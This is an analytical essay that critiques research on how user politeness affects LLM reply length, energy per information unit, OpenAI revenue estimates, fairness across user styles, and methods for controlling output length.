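None of these figures is an estimate for ChatGPT or Claude. The main experiment handled one conversation at a time, at high numerical precision, without the specialised software that many services use. A service that processes many conversations together can fetch the model's parameters once for all of them, so each output token uses much less energy. The 35-to-1 ratio is therefore probably too high for commercial services.

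Input is also cheaper than output, but by a smaller margin. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Input that the service has already processed and stored costs $1 per million tokens, which makes it cheaper to resend a long conversation with a "thank you" at the end.

### Information per watt-hour

The cooking simulation measured energy as well as words and nuggets. The table shows how many nuggets each type of user got per watt-hour.

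| User profile | DeepSeek-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpolite | 1.65 | 2.04 | 1.97 |
| Polite and engaged | 1.98 | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| Engagement-seeking | 1.60 | 2.08 | 1.91 |
| Hyperefficient | 1.86 | 2.70 | 2.14 |
| Impolite | 1.33 | 2.01 | 1.64 |

Impolite users got the least information per watt-hour on all three models. On DeepSeek, they got 1.331 nuggets per watt-hour, 32.7% fewer than the 1.979 that polite and engaged users got. The reductions were 21% on Llama and 27% on Qwen. The abstract's figure of up to 48% fewer is wrong because it uses the impolite result as the baseline, and 1.979 is 48.7% higher than 1.331.

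On DeepSeek, engagement-seeking users used the most energy per step, even though they got more information per watt-hour than impolite users did. Dividing nuggets per step by nuggets per watt-hour gives an approximate energy use per step of 0.86 Wh for hyperefficient users, 0.94 Wh for polite and engaged ones, 1.30 Wh for impolite ones and 1.35 Wh for engagement-seeking ones.

The gap between polite and impolite users is also wider per watt-hour than per word. On Llama, polite and engaged users got 11% more nuggets per word but 26% more per watt-hour, so impolite conversations must have used more energy per word of reply. Some of that energy may have gone into processing the conversation history or writing the list of politeness strategies that the experiment required, neither of which adds to the word count.

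Elsweiler and colleagues call the more engaging styles "polite polluters". But the table doesn't support a general link between politeness and waste, since polite and engaged users had the highest ratio on two models and the second highest on the third. The profiles also differed in how many questions they asked, so neither the energy figures nor the word counts can isolate the effect of tone.

### The revenue estimate

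Alavi and colleagues estimate how much OpenAI earns from the longer replies to non-polite requests:

14 tokens × $12 per million tokens × 2.2 billion requests a day ≈ $369,600 a day.

That is about $11 million a month, which they describe as roughly 3% of OpenAI's revenue. The arithmetic is correct, but most of the inputs are doubtful. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Extra revenue per day |
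|---|---|
| None (published estimate) | $369,600 |
| 12.4 tokens, the unadjusted difference | $327,000 |
| $30 per million, the price of GPT-4 Turbo | $924,000 |
| $10 per million, the price of GPT-4o | $308,000 |
| 20.8% of requests already polite, as in WildChat | $293,000 |

The paper gives $12 as the price of GPT-4 output, which doesn't match any of the prices on OpenAI's model pages. Those pages list output per million tokens at $60 for GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo (the model used in the experiment) and $10 for GPT-4o. OpenAI may have changed its prices.

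The price and the number of requests are both for OpenAI's API, which companies use to build the models into their own products. However, the estimate applies one price to all requests, including those to much cheaper models. It also assumes that courtesy affects replies to API requests as it affects replies to WildChat messages. People typed the WildChat messages into a chat window, whereas software writes many API requests, often with long fixed instructions that are neither polite nor rude.

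The 2.2 billion figure appears in almost the same words in a statistics article from SQ Magazine (2025), which gives no source for it. The article also gives ChatGPT's traffic as 2.3 billion messages a week. OpenAI's own figure, reported in Cyber Daily's *ChatGPT answers 2.5bn user prompts every day* (2025), was 2.5 billion a day, more than seven times as many. If the 2.2 billion is a garbled ChatGPT total, the estimate fails, because most ChatGPT users were on the free version and subscribers pay by the month, so a longer reply would cost OpenAI money instead of earning it.

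The claim about 3% of OpenAI's revenue is implausible even without checking the other inputs. Fourteen tokens are about 3% of an average reply in the experiment, so the claim would require nearly all of OpenAI's revenue to come from output tokens sold through the API. The estimate of $135 million a year is also less than 0.7% of OpenAI's annualised revenue, which had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's API business grew by $1 billion ARR last month*.

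A company can calculate its own costs more reliably. At GPT-4 Turbo's prices, 12.4 fewer output tokens save $372 per million requests, and the two extra prompt tokens cost $20. The net saving is about $350, roughly 2% of the cost of those requests.

### Who gets less information

Elsweiler and colleagues argue that it could be unfair if answers differ with the user's style. Politeness varies with culture, age and situation, so a model that tells courteous people more will systematically tell some groups less. They cite research showing that "please" is routine in British requests but that Americans often avoid it, especially when one person has power over the other. They also cite a master's thesis on ChatGPT use in which women tended to hedge and men tended to make direct requests. They think users shouldn't have to be polite to get information, particularly when under stress.

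The argument is reasonable, but the evidence that models treat people this way is weak. Hyperefficient users in the simulation got fewer nuggets than engagement-seeking users, but they also asked fewer questions. In the WildChat experiment, direct requests got slightly longer replies than polite ones. Neither experiment compared real users from different cultures.

If the number of questions explains most of the gap, some people may miss useful information because they don't know what to ask. Making the model ignore tone wouldn't help them. Elsweiler and colleagues suggest adding a short note that the reply is concise, with an option to expand the reply. This would help curt users whatever the cause of the gap.

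Getting less information isn't always a disadvantage. Someone who types "next" while cooking probably wants only the next step. Elsweiler and colleagues acknowledge that long replies can disadvantage people who are short of time, attention or bandwidth. If the extra text in replies to polite users is mostly padding, those users are worse off.

A study of students gives some reason to doubt that longer explanations help. In *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) analysed conversations between undergraduates on an artificial intelligence course and a tutor based on GPT-4o mini. They found 1,718 cases, from 152 students, in which a student was still confused after one reply, received another, and then wrote back. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels for confusion and understanding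 agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample.

The tutor's replies to confused students averaged 442 words. Each additional 100 words was associated with 20% lower odds that the student's next message showed understanding (odds ratio 0.80, 95% range 0.72 to 0.89) and 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. Students showed understanding in 11.7% of cases overall, and 20% lower odds would reduce that to about 9.6%. Understanding followed 16.2% of the shortest quarter of replies and 6.1% of the longest quarter.

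The study is correlational, so it doesn't show that reply length caused the confusion. A hard problem could lead to a long explanation and still leave the student confused. The measure of understanding is also generous because it includes students who moved to a new topic without expressing further confusion, some of whom may have given up. The researchers didn't examine how politely the students wrote.

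Replies with an analogy, comparison or example also had about twice the odds of being followed by understanding, after accounting for length. Only 5.2% of the replies had one, so this estimate is imprecise. Encouragement and acknowledgement of difficulty had no detectable association with understanding. If these associations are causal, a good example would help a confused student more than another 100 words or a warmer tone.

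### Asking for a length

The simplest remedy is for users to state the length they want. Alavi and colleagues tried this by adding a request for a specific number of tokens to the question "What is earthing?"

| Tokens requested | Tokens returned | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 118 | +18% |
| 150 | 152 | +1% |
| 200 | 211 | +6% |
| 250 | 237 | −5% |
| 300 | 306 | +2% |

The paper concludes that prompting may not be a reliable way to control costs. That is fair for a company that needs exact figures, but the results are good enough for most readers. Replies missed the requested length by about 6% on average, and a reader who asked for 200 tokens and got 211 would not notice. The trial covered one question and apparently one reply per length, so it is weak evidence of how often larger misses occur.

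Newer research tests length requests on a much larger scale. LIFEBench, a 2025 benchmark, has 10,800 test cases that combine 360 tasks, ten target lengths and three kinds of limit (exactly, at most and at least). *LARFT* (2026), which concerns training models to follow length instructions, uses two of LIFEBench's measures: the share of replies within an acceptable distance of the target, and the average miss relative to the target, like the 6% above. *Length Value Model* (2026) adapts the benchmark to count tokens instead of words or characters, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

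*Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) tests whether a prompt alone can make 11 models produce an exact length in one attempt, including summaries of 5, 50 and 120 words. Users rarely need an exact length. "At most 150 words" is usually a better request than "exactly 150 words" because it doesn't encourage padding when the answer is short.

Developers can also control length through settings. OpenAI's help page describes a hard cap on output tokens and a verbosity setting of low, medium or high, which affects detail but sets no firm limit. Developers can't set a minimum length. A cap can cut off the main point, so it works best as a backup limit.

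A general instruction to be brief can remove useful content along with padding. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* guide warns that "Be concise" sometimes makes replies too short, and recommends listing what a short answer must keep, such as the conclusion, supporting evidence and any important caveat. The right instruction also depends on the model. GPT-5.6 tends to be more concise than its predecessor, while GPT-6 Astra tends to give detailed, formatted replies, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*.

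Elsweiler and colleagues propose letting users save a preference for brief or detailed replies. The model would then need to rely less on users' politeness to determine how much detail to give. Users wouldn't have to repeat the instruction in every message, but they would still need a way to override it when a question needed more detail.

Alavi and colleagues instead suggest charging customers only for the lowest possible number of output tokens for their prompt. This would be hard to apply to open-ended requests, which have no obvious shortest answer.

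Elsweiler and colleagues propose a measure called Style-Response Parity to check whether a model treats different user styles fairly. It would compare the nuggets and efficiency that each style gets. On DeepSeek, for example, hyperefficient users got 74% as many nuggets as engagement-seeking users, but a fair test would need matched prompts.

It would also need to specify what should be equal. Elsweiler and colleagues recommend similar informational density across styles, but longer replies would still contain more information. Requiring the same number of nuggets as well would make all replies the same length, so the model couldn't adapt to what people want. A better standard would give every style the same vital nuggets, such as the cooking time and the safety warning, and let the user's stated preference determine the amount of optional detail.
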